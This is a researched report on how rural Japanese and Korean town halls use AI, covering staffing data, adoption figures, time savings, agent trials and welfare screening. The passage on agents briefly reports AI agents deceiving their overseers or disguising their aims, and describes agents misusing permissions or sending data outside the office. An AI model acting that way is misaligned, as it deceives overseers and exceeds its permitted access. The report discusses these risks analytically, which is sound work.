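# AI staffing of public administration in depopulating Japanese and Korean localities

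## Why are rural town halls in Japan and South Korea short of staff?

Municipalities across rural Japan and South Korea are losing residents, and many struggle to staff their offices. Both countries use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of the work, including transcribing meetings, sorting applications for nursery places, identifying altered buildings for the tax office and drafting plans. How much of the work AI can take over depends on what the offices lack and who in them holds which powers.

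### Who runs a town hall

A municipality is the lowest tier of self-government. In Japan it is a city, town or village within a prefecture; in South Korea it is a city, county or district, usually under a province or a metropolitan city. *地方公共団体の人材育成に向けた効果的な研修のあり方について* (総務省, 2026), a report on staff training from Japan's interior ministry, counts 1,741 municipalities in Japan, and 926 of them are towns and villages. *AIの利活用を含む自治体DXについて* (石川, 2026), by an official at the same ministry, counts 532 with 10,000 residents or fewer and 11 with a million or more. South Korea has just under 230 municipalities.

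Japanese residents elect their mayor and assembly separately. The mayor drafts the budget and directs the staff, and the assembly votes on the budget and on ordinances (local by-laws). The municipality recruits its permanent officials mostly by competitive examination, and they stay on when a mayor loses an election. When one of them grants a benefit or revokes a licence, the letter goes out in the mayor's name. Lawyers call a decision like this, which directly fixes someone's rights or duties, an administrative disposition. They call the office-holder in whose name it takes effect the administrative agency, a status the clerk does not have even after handling the whole file.

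Korean residents likewise elect a mayor, county head or district head and, separately, a council. The constitution guarantees the council but allows local rules only "within the limit of Acts and subordinate statutes" (translation reproduced in Joo, Choi and colleagues, *Local Government in Korea*, 2025).

At least in Japan, work required by national law also takes up most of the working day. A 総務省 study group on the future of local government concluded in *持続可能な地方行財政のあり方に関する研究会 報告書* (2025) that municipalities now have to spend most of their resources on these duties, which include long-term care insurance, health insurance, nursery places, schools, roads and water pipes.

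In Shimane, a rural prefecture on the Sea of Japan coast, municipalities and their joint bodies employed 10,157 people in April 2025, according to the prefecture's own breakdown (島根県, *部門別職員数の状況*). Of these employees, 38% worked in welfare, education or the fire service, where national standards often set how many people a town must employ. Only a third worked in the general offices (planning, tax, farming, public works), whose staffing a mayor can adjust fairly freely. Even these offices do a good deal of work required by law, such as assessing taxes.

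A small municipality has much the same duties as a large one. Pippu (比布町), a town in Hokkaido, had 3,471 residents at the start of 2024 and 67 regular employees on its main account.

### Fewer residents, and fewer of working age

Official projections show Japan's population falling 17%, from about 126 million in 2020 to about 105 million in 2050. The working-age population, from which offices hire, is expected to shrink faster. The study group at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) expects it to fall 26%, from 75.1 million to 55.4 million, over the same period. The 2050 figure may be too high, because the projection assumed 760,000 births in 2024 and the actual number was about 690,000. By 2050, more than 40% of municipalities will have under 10,000 residents.

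South Korea's demographic decline started later than Japan's and is moving faster. Its population has fallen since 2021, and *Beyond the Demographic Cliff* (Draudt-Véjares, 2025) cites a projected drop in the population aged 15 to 64 from 37.6 million in 2016 to 25.9 million in 2050. Rural areas aged first because young people have been moving to the big cities for decades. In October 2021 the Korean interior ministry designated 89 cities, counties and districts as population-decline areas, most of them rural counties, using an index of measures such as population change, ageing, the movement of young people and fiscal strength.

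Local officials share the ministry's worry. In a business association's January 2026 survey of 100 local governments outside the Seoul region, 77% rated their risk from population decline as high and 64% expected it to be worse in five years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *77% of Non-Metropolitan Local Governments Face High Risk of Regional Extinction*. The published answers cover residents and jobs, but not whether town halls are short of staff.

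### Are there fewer staff?

In Japan, the number of local government employees has changed little in recent years. It fell from a peak of 3.28 million in 1994 to 2.74 million in 2016, according to the internal affairs ministry's *令和６年地方公共団体定員管理調査結果の概要* (総務省, 2024). According to the ministry's *令和７年地方公共団体定員管理調査結果の概要* (総務省, 2025), it had risen slightly to 2.81 million by April 2025, and municipalities outside the largest cities had lost only 969 employees, or 0.1%, in a year.

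Prefectural figures do not point to a rural staffing collapse hidden by the national totals. Kagawa, on the island of Shikoku, lost almost 6% of its population between 2015 and 2024, while municipal staff per 10,000 residents rose from 110 to 123, according to 香川県's *市町村の総職員数の推移／人口１万人当たりの市町村職員数の推移（県内・全国）*. Most of the growth was in cities and joint bodies, while the towns' own staff stayed at around 1,630 from 2016 onwards. In mountainous Nagano, the municipal workforce fell to a low of 21,442 in 2015 and had recovered to 22,390 by 2025, according to 長野県's *令和７年地方公共団体定員管理調査結果のポイント*. Nara, by contrast, lost 126 municipal staff in the latest year, according to 奈良県's *県内市町村の定員、給与及び勤務条件の状況について* (2026).

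Some of the recent growth in staff numbers is temporary. Japan is raising the retirement age for local officials in steps, so in alternate years nobody reaches it. Nagano Prefecture gives this as one reason for its latest increase, along with expanding services.

Recruitment is part of the problem. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) reports that the ratio of applicants to successful candidates in local government examinations has fallen to a record low, and is lower still in towns and villages. It also reports that more officials in their twenties or younger are resigning. A low ratio does not by itself mean that posts go unfilled, since a post with only two applicants can still be filled.

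Specialist posts do go unfilled. The study group at 総務省 found that local governments outside the big urban regions, including prefectures, hire fewer engineers than they plan to. Public health nurses and digital specialists are also scarce, and 60% of Japan's IT engineers work in the Tokyo area. In some municipalities, general clerks now write the specifications for road repairs and cannot tell whether they are sound. 石川 counts 189 municipalities of up to 50,000 people with one person or nobody in charge of information technology. These offices would have to buy an AI system, set it up and notice when it goes wrong.

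### What the Korean count measures

South Korea had 313,924 local government officials at the end of 2025, 1,281 (0.4%) fewer than a year earlier. The ministry attributed the fall to a rise of 2,818 in the number of officials on leave, to 33,948, most of whom were on parental leave (Herald Business, 2026). This explanation works only if the total excludes people on leave. If so, the number of people holding jobs grew by about 1,500, and roughly one official in ten was absent.

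"Shortage" in Korea could mean fewer posts, unfilled posts or more work. The figures show no sign of fewer posts, although they count people and don't directly measure how many jobs the ministry has authorised. They fit much better with posts whose holders are absent. When a welfare officer takes a year of parental leave, a county office is as short-staffed as if the post had been cut, and a small team may have no one to cover. A headcount can't show whether each official also has more work.

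New appointments have fallen since 2021, and dropped 13.5% in 2025 to 16,243. The decline could reflect a lack of candidates or a lack of vacancies. The cause should become clearer as retirements open more posts, because the number of officials reaching retirement age rises from 4,550 in 2026 to 9,273 in 2028.

These national figures do not separate out the depopulating counties, and Seoul and neighbouring Gyeonggi Province alone account for a third of the total. A rural county could be losing staff quickly while the national figure stays the same, so there is less evidence of a specifically rural staffing crisis in Korea than of a rural population crisis.

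### Cohorts, cuts and orders from above

A lack of young workers, the first explanation Japanese ministries usually give, will surely cause shortages in the future, but it explains the current ones less well. The largest group of Japanese town hall employees was born in the second baby boom of the early 1970s, when more than two million children were born each year. They will retire around 2040, when the cohort in its early twenties will be about a third of their size. Town halls already complain of shortages, before this wave of retirements.

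Past staff cuts explain some of the present shortage in Japan. Local governments reduced their staff by over half a million between 1994 and 2016, and the Chiba prefectural government puts the 2025 total at 14% below the peak. Much of this reduction was government policy. In 2005 the interior ministry asked local governments to publish five-year plans for reducing their workforces. Nagano's municipalities lost 8% of their staff by 2010, though mergers in those years may account for part of the drop. Offices that stopped hiring engineers during this period now have few experienced ones.

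Meanwhile, the work kept growing. The number of people certified as needing long-term care rose from 2.56 million in 2001 to 6.94 million in 2023, and each certification involves a home visit, a doctor's opinion and a panel review. Bridges more than fifty years old made up 30% of the stock in 2020 and will make up 75% in 2040. Parliament has also added duties, often requiring plans. 石川 lists recent statutes under which municipalities may end up drawing up separate plans on children, dementia, food waste and plastics.

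In 2023 Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications rewrote its guidance on personnel policy and expected every municipality to revise its own policy to match. 311 towns and villages have a policy that they have never revised and do not plan to revise. Of these, 72% told the ministry that they could not spare the people.

The Japanese shortage seems to be mainly a matter of too much work for a roughly constant number of staff, along with a lack of specialists. Town halls also have too few recruits in general, and this will get much worse. Drafting software helps an office with too much paperwork. It is less clear how AI would help a town with no civil engineer, although the study group at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) hopes that AI can organise information well enough to make up for some missing expertise. For pointless paperwork, dropping the requirement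 would be cheaper than using AI.

### What small municipalities say

Many small offices would agree with that last point. In June 2026 the research institute 地方自治総合研究所 published *小規模自治体における事務負担の現状把握と改善策に関するアンケート 集計結果*, the results of a workload questionnaire sent to 290 small municipalities, of which 60 (20.7%) replied.

Respondents rated digital work and infrastructure upkeep as heavier burdens than their importance warranted. The researchers suspect that digital work is a burden because of the nationally mandated switch to standardised computer systems. Yet respondents put more hope in digitalisation than in any other remedy. Abolishing, transferring or simplifying tasks came second, though some respondents disagreed.

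In written comments, several officials complained that surveys and plans for the state and the prefecture take up time meant for residents, and one office said this questionnaire was a burden too. Asked how it copes with the plans and inquiries, another office answered "each employee's effort and sacrifice". Some places already use AI for the paperwork. In one, staff decide the outline of a plan and leave some of the writing and summarising to software. On hiring, one municipality wrote that it holds regular examinations and often ends up appointing nobody. Another gets details from neighbouring towns of candidates who failed their second round, to see whether any would like to try again.

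The sixty replies show that these problems occur and how people inside the offices describe them, but not how common the problems are. Any bias could run in either direction, because overstretched offices had less time to answer and aggrieved ones had more reason to. A similar survey in 2017 drew 195 replies. The researchers suspect survey fatigue, but they also changed the format, and the new questionnaire had up to 38 questions, compared with 16 in 2017, so the drop is weak evidence of a growing burden.

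Headcounts and questionnaires don't show how heavily a small office can depend on the skill and devotion of individual officials. In *小規模自治体の持続可能性に関する研究会 中間報告*, 大杉 and 坂本 (2026) report on a visit to Ueno, a mountain village in Gunma Prefecture, where they found this dependence. The compact office serves residents closely because officials know them and one another, but the village has no sure way of passing on what those officials know, so one resignation can matter more there than a percentage-point change in the national staffing total.

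### Half the staff by 2040

Japan's official case for much smaller municipal offices dates from 2018. The Study Group on Local Government Strategy for 2040, convened by the interior minister, worked backwards from around 2040, when the second baby-boom generation retires. Its second report, that July, proposed a "smart local government" that would automate every clerical task AI and robotics can process and keep staff for work that only people can do. The report said municipal offices should be able to perform their proper functions with half the staff of the past.

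The panel used "half" as a condition for designing the system and set no schedule of dismissals. It reasoned that the recruits would not exist, whatever anyone decided. The idea entered formal policy-making the same month, when the prime minister's standing advisory council on local government took up the 2040 theme, with a brief that covered cooperation between municipalities and sharing work with private and community bodies (堀内, 2019, *第32次地方制度調査会「2040年頃から逆算し顕在化する地方行政の諸課題とその対応方策についての中間報告」の読み方*). The council's work led to the law that requires municipalities to adopt standardised computer systems.

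Local governments nonetheless employed about 70,000 more people in 2025 than in 2018. The ministry's tone has also changed. Its 2025 study group treats the shortage as a present problem and presents automation alongside other options, such as dropping tasks, sharing them between municipalities or transferring them to prefectures.

### Four kinds of AI, five levels of involvement

"AI" in a town hall can mean quite different software. 石川 sorts it into four kinds.

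Rule-based AI applies rules that people wrote in advance. Saitama City uses it to match several thousand children to nursery places, which used to take staff about 1,500 hours and now takes tens of minutes. Machine-learning AI learns patterns from past data and uses them to predict or classify. The city of Kawagoe uses it on aerial photographs to find buildings that may have changed, so that the tax office can investigate. Generative AI produces text, images or code on request. San'yō-Onoda, in Yamaguchi Prefecture, has an application that consults the city's ordinances and assembly minutes and drafts replies for officials to give in the assembly. An AI agent carries out a series of steps toward a goal, either following a fixed workflow or choosing the steps itself. As late as August 2026, the ministry's example of an agent came from a private company, whose software selects a product for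 a customer and sends the sales email.

Saitama has well over a million residents and Kawagoe about 350,000, and both are within commuting distance of Tokyo. Only San'yō-Onoda, with about 60,000 residents, is depopulating.

For questions of power, the role software plays in a decision matters more than the kind of software it is. In assigning nursery places, for example, AI can work at three levels. At the lowest, it prepares material by reading the application forms and putting them in a table. At the second, it recommends which child should get which place, and an official checks the recommendation before it takes effect, which is called human review. At the third, AI decides the case, and the family receives a binding answer that no official has examined.

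The fourth level is setting the rules, such as how much weight a night shift or a sibling already at the nursery should carry. These rules apply to every applicant, and Japanese municipalities add their own criteria to suit local conditions. Collective decision-making authority is the power to set the rules, budgets and plans that bind a community. In both countries it belongs mainly to the mayor or county head and the assembly. The fifth level is holding elected office, which brings formal authority, the legal power to make binding decisions in one's own name, and the risk of losing the next election.

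A system's level on paper may differ from its level in use. If officials approve every proposed nursery list without reading it, the software has practical control, meaning that its output determines who gets a place, even though the mayor still has formal authority. This is most likely to happen in an understaffed office, because careful review takes the hours that the software was supposed to save.

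## How much office work does AI do, and what would agents add?

Japan's interior ministry (総務省) surveys every prefecture and municipality each year on the AI tools they use. All 1,788 replied to the latest survey, reported in *自治体における生成AI導入状況（令和７年度）* (2026). As of 31 October 2025, all 47 prefectures and all 20 designated cities (big cities with some prefectural powers) had generative AI. Of the other 1,721 municipalities, 45.6% (about 785) had it.

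Adoption is rising fast. In *自治体におけるAIの利活用促進に向けて*, ministry official 松葉 (2025) gives the shares from the previous round, ten months earlier, as 87.2%, 90.0% and 29.9%. If ordinary municipalities kept up that pace, most now have generative AI.

The ministry counted a product only if the office paid for it under a contract or used it as office-wide policy, which excluded clerks' private ChatGPT accounts. The figures don't show how many people in each office use the software, or how often.

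Older kinds of AI are more widespread. According to 総務省's *自治体におけるAI・RPA活用促進（令和７年度）* (2026), 62% of ordinary municipalities have non-generative AI, mostly to turn speech into text and to read paper forms. Across all local governments, 71% use AI in some form. Jiji Press' *Japan Weighing AI Agents for Understaffed Local Govts* (2026) gives 74% because it includes 48 bodies that have only robotic process automation (RPA), software that repeats a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes. The 466 bodies that had neither AI nor RPA were all ordinary municipalities.

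### Is adoption lowest where the shortage is worst?

This is probably true, but the ministry's figures are not detailed enough to confirm it. The ministry sorts local governments into only three classes, and the class of ordinary municipalities includes both cities of several hundred thousand people and villages of a few hundred. It does not publish a finer breakdown by population or separate figures for depopulating localities.

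Officials and their advisers believe that small municipalities lag in adopting AI. In a January 2025 paper, 総務省 attributed the lack of adoption, chiefly in small municipalities, to a shortage of know-how. A member of the ministry's working group on AI repeated the point that July and asked for cheaper tools, according to 総務省's *自治体における AIの利用に関するワーキンググループ（第６回）議事概要* (2025).

Survey answers on the obstacles to robotic process automation (RPA) suggest that not knowing where to start is mainly a problem for smaller governments, while a lack of people to set up the software is common at every size. Among ordinary municipalities, 222 said they did not know where to start, and 173 said they had not looked into RPA enough to know what the problems were. Only two prefectures gave the first answer, and no designated city gave either. About 57% of ordinary municipalities named a lack of people to do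 the work, compared with 72% of prefectures and 75% of designated cities.

Losing residents does not by itself seem to stop a local government from adopting AI quickly. Yokosuka, a naval port south of Tokyo, lost about 10.5% of its population between 2015 and 2026. According to the city's digital government office, the mayor asked on 29 March 2023 whether the city could do something with ChatGPT, and all staff gained access on 20 April. But Yokosuka still has 364,000 residents, 3,218 regular employees and a dedicated digital office.

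Some very small places have started using AI too. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026) includes Tōbetsu, a shrinking town in Hokkaido, which transcribes meetings with older AI, summarises them with generative AI and has tried out a tool that answers questions using the town's own documents. In Nishiawakura, a mountain village in Okayama Prefecture with well under 2,000 people, generative AI sorts residents' comments from workshops. The ministry picked these cases as models, so they show that small municipalities can use AI, but not how many do.

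### What offices write with generative AI

The most common use of AI is drafting greetings, the short speeches that mayors and senior officials give at ceremonies. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) received 1,292 reports of this use. It also received 1,131 reports of summarizing minutes, 1,085 of drafting answers for the assembly, 1,052 of writing emails, 997 of project proposals, 799 of computer code (mostly spreadsheet macros), 731 of draft plans and 416 of draft by-laws. The figures count reports rather than municipalities. Only 1,244 bodies answered this part of the survey, fewer than the 1,292 reports of greetings, so offices with several products presumably answered once for each.

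Almost all of this is preparatory text, the lowest of the five levels of involvement. Much of the heavy routine work in a town hall, such as insurance, tax and care certification, relies on residents' personal files, and few offices let staff use generative AI with them. By October 2025, 853 local governments had written rules on its use. Of these, 654 reported allowing staff to enter information that is public or soon will be, 293 allowed internal policy material, and only 49 allowed data from the systems that hold residents' records. In most offices, a clerk can use AI to draft a sports-day speech but not to check a family's insurance record. Security rules and network design probably limit the use of AI more than the models' abilities do.

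The obstacle to using generative AI that offices named most often was doubt about the accuracy of its output, followed by a lack of people and then the risk of leaking confidential information.

Cost seems to matter less. Offices most often reported that generative AI cost zero yen to set up (705 reports) and to run (468), but the form told them to enter zero if they did not know the cost, which seems to account for about 366 and 340 of those answers respectively. The figures for older AI are more useful. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) found that most offices paid no more than a million yen to set up speech recognition, form-reading or a chatbot, and no more than two million yen a year to run it, which is less than one official's salary. Even so, 642 bodies named cost as an obstacle.

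### Hours saved and posts replaced

The ministry's best-known example of time saved comes from a city of about 51,000 people, apparently Yasu in Shiga Prefecture. The city reported that the time spent on writing tasks such as greetings and emails fell from 190 hours a month to 51, a saving of 1,668 hours a year. A full-time Japanese official works about 1,800 hours a year after holidays and leave, so on paper the city has gained just under one post. Yasu is small, but it is not a depopulating locality, since it lies within commuting distance of Kyoto and its population has been steady.

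The saved hours are spread across many officials, so they don't replace a post. If 300 officials share the saving, each gains 28 minutes a month, which is too little to eliminate anyone's job. The person who used to write the mayor's greeting also answers the telephone, prepares the budget request and stands in at the counter. To remove a post, an office would have to reorganise who does what so that the freed minutes add up to one job.

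Offices mostly use the time AI saves for other work. When 総務省 asked how they used it, the most common answers were improving internal procedures (637 reports) and spending more time on residents (622). Reviewing existing programmes, starting new ones and reducing overtime were also common. Changes to the organisation's structure or rules had 113 reports, and cutting posts was not among the published answers. The time saved relieves staff in overstretched offices, but the offices still need all of them. Hyūga, a shrinking city of 58,000 in Miyazaki Prefecture, reported less late-night overtime after it began preparing assembly answers with AI.

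The figures are also not very reliable. Offices report their own savings, and the ministry gave priority to cases with large savings. In its headline on the Yasu case, the ministry mistakenly reported the 51 hours that remained as the hours saved, which suggests that nobody checked the figures carefully.

The savings reported by two smaller places may also rest on guesses. Nagayo, a town of 39,000 outside Nagasaki, told the ministry that speech recognition saves it 5,770 hours a year on meeting minutes, a cut of 57.7%. That implies the minutes previously took exactly 10,000 hours, or the full working time of five or six people. Sagae, a city of the same size in rural Yamagata, reported saving 1,200 hours, or 60%, by using form-reading AI to match tax payments to accounts, which implies a starting point of exactly 2,000 hours. Such round starting points are more likely to be guesses than totals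 from timesheets. The annual savings are also partly forecasts, because the ministry collected the answers in November and asked offices to estimate the rest of the year to March. Both places are slowly losing residents, so their figures are among the few published savings from depopulating localities.

Chiba Prefecture and eight of its cities jointly bought a system that transcribes and summarises welfare consultations. Writing the record of a consultation took 22.1% less time on average, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. This figure is much smaller than an office-wide total, but it is easier to believe because it is a per-case average for one defined task.

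Hours of paperwork are the wrong measure of AI's value to a town that has no engineer and needs technical help. Toyota City used machine learning on satellite radar data to find areas where tap water might be leaking underground, since treated water reflects the signal differently from rain. A survey planned for five years took about seven months and found more than three times as many leaks as earlier surveys. Toyota has over 400,000 residents and a rich tax base, but a small town could in principle buy the same service. It would still need someone to find the exact location of each leak and dig up the road.

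### Matching children to nurseries

How much work AI saves depends on which part of a procedure it covers, as the allocation of nursery places shows. Parents rank the nurseries they want and submit proof of their working hours. Officials check the papers and give each family points under the municipality's criteria. They then match children to nurseries. In the simplest version, they start with the child who has the most points, assign that child to the parents' highest-ranked nursery with a free place, and move on to the child with the next most points.

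Requests to place siblings together complicate this. Suppose two sisters want to attend the same nursery, but their first choice has a place only for the younger one. Moving both to their second choice may displace two children already placed there, who then need new places and may displace others in turn. Staff in Saitama City used to work through such chains by trial and error, which took up the 1,500 hours. The city then wrote its rules into a model, and the software searches for an allocation that satisfies them, though the families still need letters afterwards.

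The saving is large because the software took over the one step that a computer does far better than a person. Automating other steps saves less time. Tōkai, a village in Ibaraki Prefecture with a steady population of 38,000, used RPA to type nursery applicants' details into its system. It reported saving 120.7 hours a year, or 17% of the time the typing had taken, which left nearly 600 hours.

Saitama's result would not carry over to a small town. If the city's several thousand applicants numbered 5,000, matching them to nursery places used to take about 18 minutes per child. At that rate, a town with 40 applicants would save twelve hours a year, and probably less, because fewer children create fewer chains of linked placements. Many depopulating towns have empty nursery places and need little matching. The nearest evidence from a shrinking municipality comes from Iwaki, a city of 303,000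 on the Fukushima coast, which reported that matching software saves 680 hours a year, or 80%.

### Registering a new resident

Every municipality, however small, registers people who move in. The national standard procedure has six steps. The newcomer hands in a notification at the counter. A clerk checks its contents, checks the person's identity, accepts the notification and enters the move in the resident register. The office then notifies the newcomer's previous municipality.

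In July 2026 総務省 sketched how AI might check the notification for gaps and missing attachments and show the clerk similar past cases. A chip card could prove identity, with AI comparing the person's face with the photograph. AI could also write the confirmation, and it would decide automatically whether to accept the notification. For public assistance, long-term care and child allowance, AI would only make a first pass, and an official would check the result. So the ministry is in principle ready to consider the third level of involvement, where AI decides the case, for a procedure with little discretion (room to choose between outcomes).

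An official from Hamamatsu, the city testing these ideas, doubted some of them. Clerks there ask visitors questions and the system fills in the form, so AI that looks for missing entries would find none. The official thought AI would be more useful for understanding what a visitor wants and putting it into the notification correctly. Checking takes up much of the time, and better forms would reduce it. The official also warned that counter practices, such as how clerks establish identity, differ between municipalities, so a method that works in Hamamatsu may not work elsewhere. 総務省's minutes of the July 2026 meeting record these points without names.

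Some of the remaining work can be automated without AI. If the data in the notification pass straight into the register, nobody has to retype them. A small town can get most of that benefit from an ordinary link between two systems, provided its suppliers build one.

### Fixed workflows and free agents

When a family with children registers, it may also need health insurance, child allowance and a school place, which different desks usually handle. An AI agent could process the case across all these desks. The ministry distinguishes workflow agents from autonomous ones.

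In its example of a workflow agent, an official tells the system to arrange a business trip to another prefecture on a certain day. One agent drafts the itinerary, copying an earlier application if there is one, checking the official's calendar and working out the fares. After the official confirms the draft, a second agent compares it with the travel rules, and a third checks whether the budget has room. If neither finds a problem, approval is automatic. Staff can test each agent separately, so they know where to look when something goes wrong, and they can reuse each agent elsewhere.

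Osaka, a city of well over two million people, tested a workflow agent on the commuting notifications its employees file. The city found that the agent could cut the time spent filing and checking them by up to about 40%, and it planned to try the method next on online applications. The 40% is an upper estimate from a trial with the city's own employees, whose forms are uniform and who are easy to reach when something is missing.

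Kyoto Prefecture is testing AI agents that check invoices. An official submits the invoice, the contract and a document showing that the work or delivery is complete. Three agents then examine them separately, one in the role of the department that orders the payment, one as the treasury and one as the auditors. A fourth agent puts their findings side by side in a table. The prefecture treats a fabricated answer as unlikely if the three agree, so it checks less, and it has a person review any point on which they differ.

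The method's value depends on whether the three make different mistakes. If each overlooks a given fault 5% of the time and their errors are independent, all three overlook it about once in 8,000 cases. If all three run on the same model, or work from the same badly scanned page in which a 1 looks like a 7, they may well make the same mistakes, and the rate at which all three overlook the fault could be close to 5%. Giving them different roles helps with the problem of a shared model but not with a bad scan. Kyoto extended the trial to more departments in 2026, and the ministry's account of it gives no error rates.

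An autonomous agent chooses the steps itself. In the ministry's example, a resident enters a new address and asks for all the procedures that the change requires. The agent works out which procedures apply, decides their order, operates several computer systems and reports when it has finished. No municipality appears to run anything like this yet. In July 2026 Jiji Press described agents in local government as rare outside trials, and the ministry's example of an autonomous agent in use came from a software company, where it handled expense claims.

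Agents are difficult to control. Older systems limit what a user can open and rely on a person to decide what to do next. An official who handles a resident's move knows without thinking which files are irrelevant, but an agent may collect them anyway because nobody wrote that down. It may also use a permission granted for one purpose to change or delete something else, or send data outside the office. Tight limits would prevent much of this, but they would also remove the freedom that makes the agent useful. The ministry therefore wants rules about what an agent may do as well as what it may open. Legal responsibility for an agent's actions is a separate question.

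Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which searched more than 180,000 accounts of AI agent use posted on X. The think tank found 698 incidents related to agents deceiving their overseers or disguising their aims. These posts can't show how often this happens, because people tend to post unusual cases. The ministry mentions no incidents from a town hall.

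For small offices, the more immediate problem is that checking every case uses up too much of the time saved, as one participant in the July meeting pointed out. Offices gain when a clerk can safely leave most of the agent's cases unchecked, which requires knowing how often the agent is wrong and on which cases.

### The trials in Hamamatsu and Kobe

The ministry chose Hamamatsu and Kobe for trials in fiscal 2026. Hamamatsu's trial covers resident registration, and Kobe's covers public assistance, the means-tested benefit of last resort. The consultancy PwC helps run both trials. The teams first follow officials through their work and record what they do, including steps missing from the official flowchart. They then look for steps that AI could take over or support, try out samples or existing products, and draw up a new procedure.

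Kobe's procedure is the harder one. After an application arrives, officials enter it in the system and start several inquiries at once. They check whether other benefits could help, write to banks and other bodies about the applicant's means, find out whether relatives can give support, and may order a medical examination. They also visit the applicant at home and write up the visit. They decide once these steps are complete. The ministry suggests using AI to search for other benefits and turn a recording of the visit into a written report. It also envisages AI screening applicants for eligibility first, with an official then checking the result.

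The visit report looks like the most promising part, given Chiba's 22%. But caseworkers would be recording very sensitive conversations outside the building and would need a secure way to bring the recordings into a closed network. The bank inquiries need electronic connections to the banks more than they need AI.

Neither city's results appear to be public yet. 総務省's *地方自治体におけるAIトランスフォーメーションに関する研究会（自治体AX研究会）* (2026) sets out a plan for five meetings and an interim report by March 2027, and Jiji Press expects the final report around summer 2027. At the second meeting, due in September 2026, the study group was to hear from municipalities and companies that already use AI. The group also plans to look at shared systems that small municipalities could use.

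Both trial cities are losing residents, but neither is representative of a small town. Hamamatsu has nearly 800,000 people and Kobe about a million and a half, and each has its own digital department. In a large ward office, a clerk may register new residents all day. In a village, the same person may also handle tax certificates and the cemetery register, and process only a few moves a week. An agent that saves fifteen minutes per move will not free up a position there. It might still help by guiding a clerk who handles an unusual case once a year and has no experienced colleague to ask. The published trial plan focuses on where AI can replace or support steps in the procedure, and the researchers will miss this benefit if they record only time saved.

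### South Korea: officials' answers and counties' plans

South Korean evidence on office work is thinner, and much of it concerns perceptions. Park (2026), in *The Multilevel Effects of Organizational and Individual Readiness*, surveyed municipal officials in September 2025 and analysed 194 replies. On a scale from 1 to 7, the officials rated current use of generative AI at 5.14 for staff training, the highest score, 5.02 for writing documents, 4.92 for repetitive tasks and 4.56 for answering residents' inquiries. They expected future use to be higher for all of these, with writing documents, at 5.67, again above repetitive tasks and inquiries.

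These scores measure how far officials agree that their office uses AI for a task, not how much work AI does. A 5 means that an official rather agrees, which could reflect use every day or twice a year. The sample also leans towards enthusiasts, since 53% of respondents hold information technology posts. Only 29 respondents, or 15%, work in municipalities of fewer than 100,000 people, so the survey contains very little about rural counties.

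Park also concluded that an organisation's readiness (its strategy, rules and equipment) matters more for present AI use, while officials' individual readiness (their knowledge and attitudes) matters more for future use. The claim about present use is shaky. The overall coefficients support it, at 0.52 for organisational readiness and 0.31 for individual readiness, but when the paper splits present use into four areas, individual readiness has the larger coefficient in every one. The same people also rated both readiness and use in one questionnaire, so those who tend to give high ratings would score high on both.

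Lee and Eom (2026), in *AI Adoption and Its Characteristics in Korean Local Administration*, get closer to rural areas by studying the innovation plans that every municipality sends the interior ministry each year. They collected 475 published plans from 2020 to 2025 (none were available for 2022) and extracted 977 projects that mentioned AI. They then used a language model to group the project descriptions by meaning, which produced fifteen topics. The average number of AI projects per plan rose from 0.6 in 2020 to 3.4 in 2025, so the growth in AI projects is not only due to more plans being available.

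The fifteen topics fall into five clusters. The first covers the office itself, including better data systems and training in generative AI. The second covers surveillance and safety, from street cameras to drones that watch for forest fires. The third covers direct services to residents, such as inquiry services and libraries. The fourth covers streets and the urban environment, including traffic signals and recycling machines. The fifth and largest combines care for older people with schooling, job-seeking and local industry.

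The mix differs between the 89 officially designated population-decline areas and places with no such designation:

| Topic | Population-decline areas | Undesignated areas |
|---|---|---|
| Care for older people, preventing lonely deaths | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Training staff in generative AI | 22.9% | 18.3% |
| Data systems for administration | 11.1% | 7.5% |
| AI monitoring of street cameras | 6.9% | 8.0% |
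| Answering residents' inquiries | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| All other topics | 11.1% | 30.2% |
| Number of projects | 262 | 602 |

Shrinking places thus concentrate on a few basic needs, while others also try AI in job interviews, road inspection and museums. Lee and Eom attribute the regional differences more to administrative capacity than to technical infrastructure. They may be right, but they measured neither directly, and age alone explains a good part of the table. A county with many residents in their eighties will plan more elderly care and fewer practice interviews for young job-seekers, however capable its officials are.

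The plans also don't show whether a county spent the money, whether the system worked or whether it is still running. Municipalities that publish their plans may be keener on AI than the rest. Thirty-six municipalities contributed no AI project. Among rural counties, Yeongam and Haenam in the far south-west and Danyang in the central mountains had the most projects, with eight each over the whole period, compared with 36 in Gangnam, a wealthy district of Seoul.

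Counties repeatedly list a health service for older residents that uses AI and connected devices to help monitor their health. In 2025 Sinan and Jindo, two island counties off the south-west coast, listed it under work efficiency, as a way of improving AI and digital skills. Danyang listed essentially the same service under reaching people whom the administration overlooks. Danyang's label seems to fit better. The service may well help a short-staffed health centre monitor more people, but it does little of the county office's paperwork, and somebody still has to phone or visit when a reading looks wrong.

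## How well does AI judge who needs welfare or protection?

Some municipal offices use AI to screen households, scoring or ranking them before an official looks at them. A mistake can leave a family without money for food or a child in danger. South Korea has run a national screening system since 2015 to find households in crisis that welfare has missed. Japan has concentrated on child abuse, where the best-documented tools are a risk score in Mie Prefecture and a national tool that the government shelved before release.

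### How Korea's system draws up its list

In February 2014 a mother and her two adult daughters took their own lives in Songpa, a district of Seoul. They were ill and short of money, and they received no welfare. The Ministry of Health and Welfare responded with a system that looks for households in crisis without waiting for them to apply. The system started in December 2015 (신, 2026, *위기가구 지원 10년 새 44배 급증…복지 지원율 역대 '최고'*).

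Public bodies and companies send the ministry records that may be signs of hardship, such as electricity or water cutoffs, overdue health insurance premiums, large medical bills and business closures. 신 (2026) reported in November, in *취약계층 144만 가구에 난방비 약 37만원…위기가구도 30만원 긴급 지원*, that the ministry is expanding the data to 50 types of record. The system links each person's records, and a statistical model picks out the people who seem most likely to need help.

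The state's welfare computer system sends the names to the city or county, which passes them to its township and neighbourhood offices. An officer looks up the records, contacts or visits the person, asks about living conditions and decides whether to offer support. Municipalities can also select names from the same data themselves. The software therefore works at the second level of involvement, because it recommends whom to check on and an official decides whether anyone gets a benefit.

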